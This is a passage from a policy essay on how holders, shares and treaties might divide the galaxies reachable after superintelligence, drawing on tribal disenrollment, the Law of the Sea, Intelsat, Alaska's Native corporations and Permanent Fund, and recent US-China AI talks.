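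Some removals of tribe members look suspicious. The Picayune Rancheria of the Chukchansi Indians in California removed roughly 600 people in 2007. *The Reluctant Watchdog* (Galanda, 2016) reports that a former vice chairwoman of the tribe lost her tribal housing, her husband lost his job at the casino, and she blamed greed over the cash payments. At the Pechanga Band, also in California, monthly payments reportedly rose from $22,431 to $30,000 after the tribe removed about 250 people. The removals would explain the whole increase only if about 1,000 people had received payments before, and casino profits may also have changed. The tribe said that it removes people who don't meet its membership requirements.

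The best statistical evidence comes from the economist Anna Malinovskaya, whose study appears in Turtle Talk's *New Scholarship Shows Tribes with Gaming Operations are 30% More Likely to Disenroll Members* (2021). Because tribes that open casinos may differ from other tribes in other ways, Malinovskaya used geography, such as a reservation's distance from a city, a highway or a state without casinos, to isolate differences in gambling that had nothing to do with tribal politics. She found that gambling made disenrollment considerably more likely. But she couldn't separate the effect of cash payments from other effects of casinos, and her geographic measures were too weak to give reliable results for the full sample of 327 tribes.

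Other sources are more cautious or stress different causes. Tulalip News' *Tribal Membership Revocations* calls an established link between payments and disenrollment "somewhat hypothetical", although its writers knew of no tribe without a casino that had disenrolled anyone. *Curing the Tribal Disenrollment Epidemic* finds a close correlation between payments per head and mass disenrollment, but traces the practice to federal policies of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, long before casinos. The ICT column points to membership rules that many tribes adopted under a 1934 federal law.

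Casinos probably make tribes more likely to expel members. Payments are the most plausible reason, but nobody has measured how much of the effect comes from them. Most tribes with casinos haven't removed members on a large scale, so kinship and shame must restrain people a good deal. These restraints would be weaker in a community of strangers who joined to get galaxies.

### Pretended values

People can also misreport what they want. A rule might try to give more to those who need more, such as people whose values require vast resources. If there is no penalty for exaggerating, everyone will claim the most allowed. Zumer and colleagues describe a 2012 result by Itai Ashlagi and others showing that when all claimants face the same upper limit, and the rule meets some basic fairness conditions, everyone gets an equal share or the limit, whichever is smaller. A rule based on stated need would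 then divide resources equally.

Lies can also spoil trades. Z was willing to give X 160 remote galaxies for 20 close ones, but X would have accepted as few as 21. Z has a reason to pretend that it loves remote galaxies, and X has a reason to pretend that it hates to part with close ones. If both bluff too hard, they miss a deal that would have helped both. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and it isn't certain that a trade would benefit both, no voluntary and unsubsidized procedure can guarantee that every worthwhile trade happens.

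An auction is harder to game when the holders are persons rather than large groups, at least until those persons start to coordinate. With equal budgets, one person among 8 billion has almost no effect on prices, so lying about what they want mostly gets them the wrong galaxies. Eduardo Azevedo and Eric Budish have shown that many market-like rules leave participants with almost no reason to lie when there are enough of them. But a community or state with half of all the points can push down the price of close galaxies by hiding how much it wants them.

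A very capable AI might detect lies about values, but it would have a harder time with people who sincerely change their values in response to incentives. Some evidence suggests that incentives can affect even how people describe their own race. Antman and Duncan (2023), in *American Indian Casinos and Native American Self-Identification*, compared survey answers in different states before and after those states allowed tribal casinos. People who reported American Indian ancestors became more likely to identify as Native American, and people who reported none became less likely to. The pattern was similar for casinos that probably didn't pay dividends, but the effects were generally larger for those that probably did.

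Most of these people can't have been lying for money, because a survey answer doesn't entitle anyone to a payment. Antman and Duncan suggest that casinos made tribal membership more valuable and tribal leaders more influential. This drew people with a plausible claim toward the identity and made people without one embarrassed to assert it. If utilitarians received most of the distant galaxies because they supposedly cared most about them, many people might likewise come to believe that they had always been utilitarians.

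The simplest protection is to give people ten galaxies each, or the same number of points, whatever they value, so that nobody gains a larger share by converting. If a rule has to take values into account, for instance to decide who gets the close galaxies, it can make people spend points on what they say they want.

Even with equal budgets, a group could cultivate a taste for something that others find horrible, then ask for galaxies in return for giving it up. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that courts could reliably recognize threats, and a threat is even harder to recognize when the people making it have convinced themselves that they mean it. A registry could refuse to enforce any contract that pays people only to refrain from something, but that would also block honest deals, such as animal lovers paying a community of ranchers to stop keeping cattle.

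## What powerful actors would accept

A rule can resist every kind of gaming and still fail because an actor strong enough to ignore it refuses to sign. Powerful actors will compare what the rule offers them with their disagreement point, which is what they expect to get without an agreement. For galaxies that nobody owns yet, that expectation is mostly a guess about who would win a race to claim them.

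Someone who has a probability *p* of winning everything should accept a certain share if

value of the share ≥ *p* × value of everything + (1 − *p*) × value of what a loser keeps

### A certain 4% or a 40% chance of everything

Suppose there are 10 billion units of resources. A government thinks it has a 40% chance of taking them all, and expects to get one unit if it loses. Negotiators offer it a guaranteed 4%, or 400 million units.

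If the government's values are linear, so that twice the resources are worth twice as much, the gamble is worth 4 billion units on average, more than the offer, and the government refuses the offer. If its values are logarithmic, each doubling of resources adds the same amount of value. The natural logarithm of 10 billion is about 23 and that of 1 is zero, so the gamble is worth 0.4 × 23, or about 9.2, on average. The offer is worth 19.8, so the government accepts it.

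In fact, it would accept far less than 4%, as long as losing really is that bad.

| What a loser keeps | Smallest share acceptable with linear values | With logarithmic values |
|---|---|---|
| One unit | 40% | 0.0001% |
| 0.01% of the total | 40% | 0.4% |
| 1% of the total | 40.6% | 6.3% |

In the last row, even the cautious government rejects 4%. Anything that makes losing safer, such as a winner known to be generous, also makes actors demand more before the outcome is decided.

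The risk of catastrophe does little to persuade an actor with linear values to accept a small guaranteed share. If a race might end in a catastrophe that leaves nothing for anybody, the chance of catastrophe has to reach 90% before a guaranteed 4% share is worth as much to that actor as racing. Overconfidence can make a deal impossible. If two such rivals each put their own chance of winning at 60%, each will demand at least 600 of the 1,000 galaxies, and no split can satisfy both.

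In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020), Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn think most actors are closer to the logarithmic case. Extra wealth matters less to them the more they have, and ordinary people seem to feel the same about power. Most would rather be sure of running their own life than take a 10% chance of running ten people's lives. Since nobody knows who will build superintelligence first, such actors should welcome an agreement that the winner will share the gains, as a kind of insurance against losing.

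But Bostrom and colleagues also expect some actors to take large risks, and one whose gamble succeeds could overtake even the richest and best-diversified investors. Others may be unusually patient. Most people care little about a galaxy that won't be useful for a billion years, but someone who expects AI to extend their life indefinitely might care a lot.

A government that answers to voters is probably cautious, since voters mostly want safety and a good income. A utilitarian who wants as much happiness as possible, or a believer who wants the cosmos full of worship, is closer to linear. AI company founders could be either, but those leading the race got there by making enormous bets. The few actors who really have a 40% chance may therefore be less cautious than most people.

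### The same galaxies in other hands

A ruler may care a great deal about who holds a country's galaxies, even if the country's total stays the same. Suppose State A has 60 residents, including a ruler who shares values X. Its people account for 600 galaxies under each of these rules, but the number the ruler controls varies widely.

| Holder | Galaxies for A's people | What the ruler controls |
|---|---|---|
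| States, by population | 600 | All 600 |
| Persons, equally | 600 | 10 |
| Communities, by membership | 600 | One vote among X's 50 members |

Suppose the ruler has logarithmic values and a 40% chance of seizing all 1,000 galaxies, and would get one galaxy if the attempt failed. By the same formula, the smallest offer the ruler would accept is about 16 galaxies. The ruler would sign a treaty that gives 600 galaxies to the state and reject one that gives ten to each resident, though both treat the country equally well. A ruler who expected to die in the attempt might settle for much less.

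Elected leaders have less to lose. They will leave office long before anyone reaches another galaxy, and they can present personal shares to voters as a gift. They may be more bothered by the size of their country's total share. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom 2025) puts the United States at 4.2% of the world's people and 26% of its economic output. Americans would get 840 million of Ord's 20 billion galaxies if shares were divided by population, and 5.2 billion if they were divided by output. The offer of 4% is therefore close to what equal shares would give the country that may be leading the race. China has around 17% of both the world's people and its output, so it would have much less reason to fight over which measure is used.

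Autocrats have traditionally needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers, which has given those people some bargaining power. Bostrom and colleagues warn that automated security and surveillance could let a regime survive without support from the elite or the public. Such a ruler would have little reason to give citizens anything.

Such a ruler might still sign a treaty that gives citizens personal shares, expecting to tell them what to do with those shares. The better the treaty protects citizens from such orders, the less likely the ruler is to sign. If an autocrat does sign, the drafters should therefore check whether the protections still work.

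Small states are the easiest to satisfy because they expect almost nothing from a race, but that also makes them easy to exploit. Bostrom and colleagues worry that AI could become persuasive enough to talk almost anyone into almost any deal, and suggest that consent might count only if the weaker party had its own capable AI adviser. A treaty could provide such an adviser to every government that asks, so that a state like Tuvalu doesn't have to rely on a stronger country to explain what it is signing.

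### Firms

Companies are not among the three kinds of holder, so a firm that expected to reach the galaxies first would get nothing in its own name. Its owners would benefit only as persons, citizens or members of a value community.

A leading AI company may have a weaker disagreement point than you would expect from its technology, because its own government can block a product or halt development of more advanced models, and could seize the company. The company needs its government's permission to win a race until it is able to defy that government.

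Bostrom's open global investment model aims to win powerful people's support by giving them a stake in AGI. One or more companies would develop AGI while selling shares to investors around the world. Rival governments could buy shares too, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. Wealthy investors and foreign officials would then have personal reasons to defend the company's property rights, and rivals would have an alternative to racing to develop AGI themselves.

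Bostrom compares the inequality of different arrangements using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. The coefficient is about 0.89 for the world's wealth, and he guesses it is 0.90 to 0.92 for stocks. If the United States nationalized AGI and every American had an equal stake, the coefficient would be about 0.96, because nearly 96% of humanity would have no stake. Open investment is extremely unequal, but slightly less so than a national project.

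Bostrom admits that people in poor countries would have very little influence under his model, but he doubts that current power holders or potential funders would accept more inclusive schemes, such as a project run by the United Nations.

His paper is about companies, not galaxies, but if companies could claim whatever their probes reached, their shareholders would own much of the cosmos, in proportion to what they had been able to invest.

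### What the very rich would give up

*If the stars were given out today* calculates what people would get if present wealth determined the shares. It counts 26 people with more than $50 billion each.

| Net worth | Milky Ways per person, by wealth | Milky Ways per person, equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Under $10,000 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| $1 billion to $50 billion | 200,000 | 2.5 |
| Over $50 billion | 5 million | 2.5 |

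Anyone in the top group with linear values would accept equal shares only if the chance of a division by wealth were below one in 2 million. Someone with logarithmic values is easier to persuade. If they would be left with a single star in the event that present wealth stopped counting, they should accept an equal share of 2.5 galaxies unless they think the chance that wealth will keep counting is above about 64%. This gives a billionaire who takes seriously the possibility that an AI or a revolution will ignore old fortunes a good reason to accept equal shares.

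The sacrifice also depends on what galaxies would cost. A rough estimate from 2026 puts the price of an average one at $250 to $25,000, in money invested today. The upper figure is the world's assets, about $500 trillion, divided by 20 billion galaxies. The lower figure is 1% of that, on the assumption that if all the galaxies sold for less than 1% of the world's assets, a later government would declare the auction unfair and reverse the sales, or shoot down the owners' probes.

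At $250 per galaxy, someone from the top group could buy 5 million galaxies for $1.25 billion, roughly 1% of that group's average fortune. At $25,000 per galaxy, the same purchase would cost $125 billion, more than most of them have. If galaxies are cheap and people may sell them, equal shares cost the very rich almost nothing, because they can soon buy back what they gave up. They will therefore resist inalienable shares much more than tradable ones.

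These prices are little more than guesses. They are based on the assumption that money invested today will keep its share of the world's wealth through the arrival of superintelligence. Critics of the estimate replied that fortunes need constant management and tend to pass to the managers or to revolutionaries. Capital also earns returns because production needs it, and advanced technology might change that. The price of nearby galaxies could be far higher if buyers want to stay in touch with the rest of civilization.

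### Equal weight or a deal among a few

In 2025 an online debate about whose values a superintelligent AI should follow turned into an argument about bargaining. It started from an old proposal to have the AI act on humanity's combined idealized values. One participant thought it unjust to count only humans. Another replied that who counts depends on power, not moral worth. In this participant's view, the AI should count the people whose cooperation its builders need, and anyone who cares about animals can use part of their own influence to protect them.

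The second participant favored equal weight for every living human because it is a focal point, an option that stands out enough for people to converge on it without much discussion. Fighting over world domination could ruin everything, so almost any reasonable split is better than a fight, and haggling over details makes a fight more likely. Simple rules are also easier to audit. If the world's powers have to check an AI's instructions, a rule that everyone counts equally leaves little room to hide favoritism.

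A skeptic answered that giving everyone in the world equal weight was too implausible to be worth discussing as a practical outcome. No negotiation had ever ended that way, the skeptic argued, and most democracies don't weigh even their own people equally. The skeptic thought a few powerful people, some of them speaking for nations, were far more likely to negotiate an ad hoc split.

Someone replied that a very unequal deal is also implausible, because those left out would panic and race, and everybody could lose the future in the fighting. Someone else asked whether anyone had shown even a 50% chance that racing would end that way, but nobody offered a calculation.

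Each side makes a different assumption about what happens if powerful actors reject equal weight. If the alternative is a catastrophic race, many of them should accept equal weight. If the alternative is another deal that suits them better, they will hold out for that deal. The skeptic has more historical support. Even the United Nations gives no weight to population in Security Council vetoes or General Assembly votes.

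Other participants disagreed about whether democracy shows that giving people equal weight can win. One argued that governments gave people rights largely because they needed productive workers. In the 1990s many American politicians expected trade to make China democratic, but China grew rich without democracy and used new technology to watch its citizens more closely. If AI does most of the work, governments will need their citizens even less. Another pointed out that no country holds a referendum before using nuclear weapons. That comparison is weaker, because dividing galaxies isn't urgent in the way a nuclear decision may be.

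The most practical argument for equal weight was that it gives everyone without much power a demand they can all support. If vegans insist on votes for animals, some believers on a vote for God, and others on votes for their ancestors, the coalition breaks up and the powerful get their way. A campaign for equal shares can similarly ask people to put off their disagreements about how to use the galaxies.

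But "one state, one share" and "keep what you have" are just as simple as equal weight, so they could also serve as focal points. An ad hoc deal would probably make states the holders, because the negotiators would mostly represent states. Supporters of personal shares would need to get the principle widely accepted before negotiations began.

### A peace treaty that leaves space for later

The powers could also agree to keep the peace now and divide space later. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, an essay by an AI alignment researcher, puts a night-watchman AI at the center of a treaty between the United States and China. This AI would start on Earth, before anyone had settled space, whereas Forethought's later version would travel on every probe.

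The major powers would negotiate a written list of the AI's duties. Each would then inspect the AI's training closely enough to be confident that it followed the list and had no hidden loyalties. The AI would prevent invasions, large-scale bioterrorism and the construction of rival superintelligences that it couldn't trust. If a country prepared to invade another, the AI would warn it that the attack would fail and, if necessary, destroy its weapons without hurting anyone. Changing the AI's duties would take a consensus of whichever countries were major powers at the time.

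The essay predicts that the powers will agree because nearly all of them would prefer peace to a dangerous race. It says they might have to make ugly concessions, such as an exception for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. It compares their negotiations to those over the US Constitution, where the states compromised on representation and the slave trade because they badly wanted a union. That precedent is less comforting than the essay suggests. The states agreed to count three-fifths of enslaved people when allotting seats in Congress, which gave slaveholders extra power, and enslaved people had no say in it.

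The night-watchman would also stop countries from claiming space too early. Suppose England had signed a treaty in 1700 that gave the other major powers all of Canada in exchange for the whole Milky Way outside Earth. Nobody today should feel bound by it, because those powers didn't speak for everyone alive or for future people, and didn't know what they were giving away. Similarly, if Singapore paid other countries to accept its claim to a large part of the universe and then launched probes, the night-watchman would stop the probes. The essay has no detailed plan for opening space to claims later.

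The first reply to the essay identified a serious problem with this. Today, war is the last resort when talks fail. If the night-watchman bans war, the treaty has to specify another fallback. On Earth that could be present property rights, but unclaimed galaxies have no owners, so there is no natural fallback for them. The powers may therefore have to settle the hardest questions before they agree to build the AI.

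The running example shows how much a deal depends on the fallback. Suppose the fallback is a race in which State A has a 50% chance of taking all 1,000 galaxies, B has 30% and C has 5%, with a 15% chance that nobody gets anything. All three have linear values, and each must consent to any deal. Nash bargaining then gives each state the number of galaxies it would expect from the race, plus a third of the remainder.

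| What happens if talks fail | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The race goes ahead | 550 | 350 | 100 |
| Space stays closed to everyone | 333⅓ | 333⅓ | 333⅓ |
| The treaty divides space by population | 600 | 300 | 100 |

A closed-space rule, which keeps space closed until all three states agree, is less neutral than it sounds because it gives each state an equally strong veto. The expected shares would change if two states merged their delegations. State A can expect 500 galaxies from racing, so it would refuse to build a night-watchman that enforced this rule. It would willingly build one that divided space by population if talks failed.

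If the treaty includes such a fallback, its drafters have already chosen holders and weights, at least provisionally. That may be better than leaving these unspecified, since the parties can still trade from that starting point. But a fallback that satisfies everyone who could start a race will tend to reflect their current strength. The essay suggests that the AI might resolve unclear rules by working out a fair bargain in proportion to each power's strength, which would do little for people who have none.

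Another reader doubted that a lack of technology was what prevented a deal. Countries could already make strong commitments with existing weapons and inspectors, but they rarely know what they want to commit to, and powerful ones have seldom deferred to impartial judges. A trustworthy AI might enforce a deal more fairly than any government, but countries would still have to agree on the terms.

### Treaties that strong states refused

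One test of what powerful states will accept came in 1982, when President Reagan refused to sign the Law of the Sea Convention because of its rules for deep-sea mining. He objected to limits on production, to making companies hand over technology, and to an amendment process that could bind the United States without its consent. He also thought the country would have too little influence over decisions. Other industrial countries shared some of these complaints. When the Convention had enough members to take effect, almost all of them were developing countries, which lacked the money and technology to mine the seabed.

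Governments therefore rewrote the mining rules in 1994. They dropped the production limits and the compulsory transfer of technology, and gave groups of states with particular interests the power to block decisions in the Seabed Authority's council. They also guaranteed a council seat to the country with the largest economy, the United States, if it joined. Germany, Japan, Britain and France became members within a few years.

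The strong states fought over votes, payments and vetoes, but they did not try to change the seabed's designation as the common heritage of mankind. Powerful governments might similarly accept a treaty that names "all persons" as holders while a council of major powers makes every important decision.

The United States still didn't join after these changes. President Clinton signed the new agreement and sent the Convention to the Senate, where treaties need a two-thirds majority. The Senate has never voted on it, and in 2012 opponents announced that they had 34 senators, enough to block it. Some saw any international authority over American companies as a loss of sovereignty, so better terms were unlikely to win them over. The acceptance test therefore shouldn't treat the United States as a single actor. A president might find a deal attractive, but 34 senators can block it, and they have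 their own disagreement point, the status quo.

The Moon Agreement has done worse. In 1979 and 1980 the L5 Society, a small group of space settlement enthusiasts, lobbied against American membership, and the United States never signed. A 2020 executive order rejected the idea that space is a global commons. Saudi Arabia joined the Agreement in 2012, signed the American-led Artemis Accords in 2022 and gave notice in January 2023 that it was leaving the Agreement, effective a year later. Many observers linked its withdrawal to its signing of the Accords. The Accords don't require anyone to leave the Agreement, and Australia has remained a party to both, but a country hoping to work with NASA may have seen little benefit in staying. Unlike the seabed rules, the Agreement gave powerful states no incentive to join, such as a guaranteed seat or a veto.

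Intelsat, the satellite body that weighted its members by expected use, succeeded where these treaties struggled, largely because it gave its strongest member, the United States, control at the start. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Intelsat's rules measured use by international telephone traffic but also counted long-distance calls to places such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico, which raised the American share of the votes. The rules also guaranteed the United States at least 50.5% of the votes.

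The allies still had some protection. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed 12.5% of the votes in addition to the American ones. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it forever. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

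European governments accepted this because they would have done badly without a deal. They considered threatening to build a rival system, but they didn't have the technology. They negotiated as a bloc and got a promise of new terms later. Those terms capped the American vote at 40% and set a date for an American company to give up managing the system.

The United States could have built the satellites alone. It wanted partners because a shared system would be a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, and because other countries had to allow ground stations on their territory. It kept the United Nations and developing countries out of the early talks, expecting them to demand one vote per nation. But it still needed developing countries' votes in the international body that allotted radio frequencies, where every country had a vote.

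A division of the cosmos would lack some of these advantages. Space probes don't need ground stations in small states such as Nauru, so those states would have less to bargain with. The Europeans also had reason to sign a temporary deal on satellites because they could expect the American lead to shrink. Forethought points out that a country whose lead in AI was growing might be less willing to promise to renegotiate later. Weaker parties would also have reason to doubt such a promise, because the strongest party might no longer need them when it came due.

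### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

The United States and China held several talks on AI in 2026, but none of the announced results deals with the ownership of space. In September they agreed to set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because President Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence". The Chinese government calls it the AI Dialogue. The American name therefore doesn't mean that the two countries have started negotiating about superintelligence in the usual sense.

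Trump and President Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, just after the US had tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety, and that Trump said they had talked about superintelligence without going into what it means. The day after the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that more than a week later, neither government had explained how this would work.

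The announcements include no limit on building superintelligence, no plan for sharing what it produces and no rule about probes leaving the solar system. A modest next step would be to adopt the clause Forethought has suggested, which would require international agreement before such probes are sent. Adopting it will be harder once either country is confident of winning a race.

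## Schemes that combine the three

Holding a galaxy, pooling it with others and administering it are separate jobs, so a rule can give them to different parties. A person could hold ten galaxies and lend eight to a community, which hires a company to look after them. Whoever drafts the rule then has to specify who can overrule or dismiss whom.

| Scheme | Name on the register | Who pools the galaxies | Who can take them back |
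|---|---|---|---|
| Loans to communities | Persons | Communities | Each lender, for her own share |
| Conditional state shares | States | States | Residents, or a court if the state breaks its conditions |
| Split pool | Persons, states and communities, in fixed fractions | Mainly states and communities | Depends on the part |

### Persons who lend to communities

Loans to communities could work like this:

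1. The registry enters ten galaxies in each person's name.
2. A person lends some of them to a community for a fixed term, say 50 years. She remains the registered holder.
3. The members vote on a plan and appoint an administrator, whom they can dismiss.
4. Before using up any galaxies, the community announces the project and gives members time to withdraw.
5. A member who leaves gets her galaxies back, or similar unsettled ones if the community has already used hers.
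6. A loan ends unless the lender renews it.

If the 30 holders of Y lend eight galaxies each, their community has 240 and they keep 60 themselves. If three of them leave and take back their galaxies, the pool falls to 216, which is still eight per remaining member. Returning galaxies to members who leave keeps a community from using for centuries the galaxies of people who have lost interest.

Fifty years is very short for a project in a galaxy that takes millions of years to reach. The rule could let members permanently commit up to perhaps half of the galaxies they own to a named project.

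### The Alaska Native corporations

The United States tried something similar, without the right to withdraw, in the Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act of 1971. The new state government and the oil companies wanted Congress to settle Native claims to Alaska's land. The act extinguished claims to more than 360 million acres (Fitzpatrick 2021, *Alaska Native Lands and the Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act (ANCSA)*). In exchange, Alaska Natives received about 45 million acres and $962.5 million.

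Congress gave most of the land to 12 regional corporations and more than 200 village corporations, and gave individuals shares in the corporations. Village corporations mostly own the surface, and regional ones own what lies beneath it.

GAO's *Regional Alaska Native Corporations* (2012), a report by Congress's audit office, describes how this worked. People with at least one-quarter Native ancestry could enroll if they were alive on December 18, 1971. The regional corporations started with 78,717 shareholders. Each received up to 100 shares in a regional corporation and, if enrolled in a village, up to 100 more in the village's corporation. Nobody could sell shares for 20 years. A 13th regional corporation, for Natives living outside Alaska, received money but no land.

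The 12 regions received about $12,500 per shareholder, but the Doyon region was entitled to about 1,350 acres per shareholder and the Sealaska region to only about 37. To reduce such disparities, the act makes each of the 12 corporations put 70% of its timber and mineral revenue into a common pot, which is divided among them in proportion to their original enrollment. Value communities could do the same. If Y's community earned 100 units from an unusually rich galaxy, it would keep 30 and put 70 into a pot divided by membership. Y would end up with 51 units, X with 35 and Z with 14.

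As the ban on selling shares neared its end, a Senate committee worried that many shareholders had too little experience with corporations to sell without losing Native ownership. In 1988 Congress extended each corporation's ban until its shareholders vote to lift it, and none had done so by 2012. But according to a White House file in the Reagan Library, the original act had assured people they could sell at fair value from 1991. Officials had shortened the waiting period under the Dawes Act, and Congress lengthened this one, so a drafter should make the date when sales can begin hard to move in either direction.

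The U.S. Code lets dissenting shareholders demand payment for their stock after certain votes, though some demands count only if the shareholders approve the purchase at the same time. Dissenters with galaxies shouldn't need that approval, because the registry can return the galaxies to them.

Alaska Natives born after the cutoff got no shares unless somebody gave or left them some. The 1988 amendments let existing shareholders vote to issue new shares to them, and a 1992 amendment let corporations include descendants regardless of their fraction of Native ancestry. Some shareholders resisted because new shares would reduce their dividends. *ANCSA made only Natives born before December 1971 corporate shareholders*, a report by Alaska Public Media (2021), found that only about a dozen of the roughly 200 corporations had issued such shares. One man in Utqiagvik had ten shares, inherited from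 his mother, and didn't qualify for the homesite lots that his village corporation offered its original shareholders.

Many shareholders did eventually agree to share with later generations. Bristol Bay Native Corporation's *BBNCs Journey to Descendant Enrollment* (2024) lists six of the 12 regional corporations as having enrolled descendants, and shareholders of two more, Bristol Bay and Bering Straits Native Corporation, approved it in October 2025. At the time of GAO's review, all the new shares for people born later returned to the corporation when the holder died. Such shares would suit communities that hold galaxies, because they can't pile up in one family or split into tiny fractions among heirs.

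The financial results have been mixed. The 12 corporations had revenues of almost $8.2 billion in 2010, but at least two had gone bankrupt earlier. Over the ten years to 2010, a holder of 100 shares typically received $3,400 to $10,000 in dividends, although the full range was $550 to about $60,000. The 13th corporation, which had no land to rely on, has been largely insolvent since 2007.

Shareholders elect the boards, but they can't sell their shares in protest, and they have no share price by which to judge the managers. Some told GAO that equity they couldn't sell had little value to them. So the act did well at keeping ownership in Native hands but less well at giving individuals control. Returnable loans would fix much of this for galaxies, since members could leave a badly run pool without selling to an outsider.

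### States that hold for their residents

States could receive shares on conditions:

1. A treaty assigns each state ten galaxies per resident.
2. The state agrees to publish accounts, hold a vote before any permanent transfer and let residents sue.
3. Each resident either receives a benefit that the treaty specifies, such as an equal payment, or can tell the registry to withdraw her ten galaxies.
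4. If the state breaks its promises, or somebody seizes power illegally, an international court suspends its control and the registry moves the galaxies into the residents' names.

In the running example, the choice in step 3 matters most to the 43 people who don't share the values of their state's largest group.

| Dissenters who withdraw their galaxies | Values X | Values Y | Values Z |
|---|---|---|---|
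| None | 600 | 300 | 100 |
| Half of each group | 550 | 300 | 150 |
| All | 500 | 300 | 200 |

Equal payments would leave the division as it is in the first row. The five holders of Z in State A would receive money, but the 50 galaxies allotted for them would be used for X.

### Alaska's Permanent Fund

Alaska has used the payment version for more than 40 years. In 1976 its voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into a fund whose principal the government can't spend. The state paid the first dividends in 1982. Legislators had wanted to pay people more for each year they had lived in Alaska since statehood, but the US Supreme Court struck down that plan in *Zobel v. Williams* (1982), and everyone now gets the same amount.

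Children qualify for the dividend, as do newcomers after a full calendar year of residence. People born later therefore do better than under the Native corporations' original rules, but anyone who moves away permanently loses the dividend.

According to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026), the fund has grown to $91.9 billion, and its latest yearly transfer supplied about two-thirds of the state's unrestricted revenue. The fund holds about $124,000 for each of Alaska's roughly 740,000 residents. Newsroom America's *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026) puts this year's payment at $1,200 per recipient, about 1% of that amount.

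Alaska law contains a formula for the dividend, but in 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money, and in 2017 the state's Supreme Court ruled that the legislature must approve the dividend in every budget. The dividend has been disputed every year since. The Alaska Legislative Finance Division's *Transaction Change Detail* (2026) shows how widely this year's proposals differed.

| Stage of the 2026 budget | Total for dividends | Per person |
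|---|---|---|
| Governor's proposal | $2.37 billion | About $3,500 |
| House | $992 million | $1,500 |
| Final law | $674 million | $1,000 |

In *How does the PFD belong to you?*, the Alaska state legislator Kevin McCabe calls the dividend "the people's money" and complains that a House committee draft set it at zero as a procedural step. His opponents could reply that residents also benefit from the schools and roads the fund pays for, and that Alaska has no income tax. Both sides have a point, but a resident can't choose how to split her share between cash and services. In 2015, when the fund was much smaller, the dividend was $2,072.

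The Alaska Permanent Fund's principal is safer than its payments to residents. The legislature can spend the fund's accumulated earnings by a simple majority, so its trustees want to merge the principal and earnings accounts and give 95% of the fund constitutional protection. Under their plan, the legislature would still decide how to use each year's withdrawal. A treaty that promised residents a benefit from their state's galaxies would have to protect both the galaxies and the benefit.

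One scheme would pay people without going through their governments. The World Economic Forum's 2016 article *Could space mining benefit everyone?* proposes that an international body license mining in space and charge royalties. The royalties would go into a fund, perhaps under the World Bank, that would pay every adult on Earth a yearly dividend. The model is Alaska's dividend. The scheme could work for asteroids, but it would need some way to reach people whose governments control their bank accounts.

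### Owning capital and receiving income

In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, an essay for the research organization Epoch AI, Trammell and Ho (2026) compare ways to share wealth once machines do most of the work. They ask how much control each plan gives people over the capital that produces that wealth, and leave aside how much money to redistribute.

- Under a universal basic income, citizens receive cash. They influence the capital only by voting for the politicians who tax and regulate it.
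- A sovereign wealth fund, such as Alaska's, makes the state a shareholder. It can vote on how companies behave and collect dividends even from companies that move abroad.
- Universal basic capital gives citizens their own shares, with votes and dividends that don't pass through the state.
- Universal basic capital with kill switches would also let owners shut down their own machines, much as workers can strike. Trammell and Ho include this mainly to illustrate the principle.

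The case for control rests on the worry that governments will stop supporting citizens whose labor they no longer need. Trammell and Ho think this may be too pessimistic, since every rich country already supports many people who can't work, particularly the old. They also point out that control includes influence over companies, and that a democratic fund voting a large block of shares might give citizens more of this influence than millions of small holdings would.

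A state could also give people cash and let them buy capital. Trammell and Ho list three reasons a state might hand out capital instead: people may save too little, widely spread ownership may protect everybody from the very rich, and a large fund may invest more cheaply than individuals can. The first two reasons favor personal shares with some limit on sale, while the third favors pooling, which a state or a community can do.

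For galaxies, income is a poor substitute for control. Nothing sent from most reachable galaxies could ever get back to Earth, so any dividend from them would have to come from what buyers paid here for the right to use them. After the buyers had paid, residents would get no further income from those galaxies and have no say in what happened there. A kill switch would hardly help at such distances. So for most of the endowment, a share is worth very little unless its holder can influence the instructions sent with the probes.

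### Releasing the endowment in stages

Any of these schemes could divide part of the endowment now and the rest later. AI 2040's supplement on space governance floats a schedule of 10% now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium, and so on. The July critic of AI 2040's epilogue suggests dividing everything within 1,000 light years now and leaving each further shell of 1,000 light years to a future competition or civic process.

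Both schedules need adjusting. If each wait is ten times longer than the last, the ninth tenth is released after a billion years, when about 3 billion of Ord's 20 billion galaxies would already be out of reach at today's rate of loss. A drafter could cap each wait at a million years. If the shells are equally thick, the first covers a small part of the Milky Way, while the last would contain about 3,600 galaxies. Releasing the nearest space first would also leave later generations only remote places, so it seems better to release a mix of distances each time.

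If space is released in stages, someone who sells everything in the first round still has a claim in the next, as they would under an Inheritance Day trust. If each stage releases a tenth of the cosmos, a badly designed rule spoils only that tenth. People born later can receive shares, and there is time to work out which digital minds deserve them. Staged release also weakens the incentive to grab as much as possible before AGI arrives. Forethought makes a related case for delaying decisions about space and making new global arrangements explicitly temporary.

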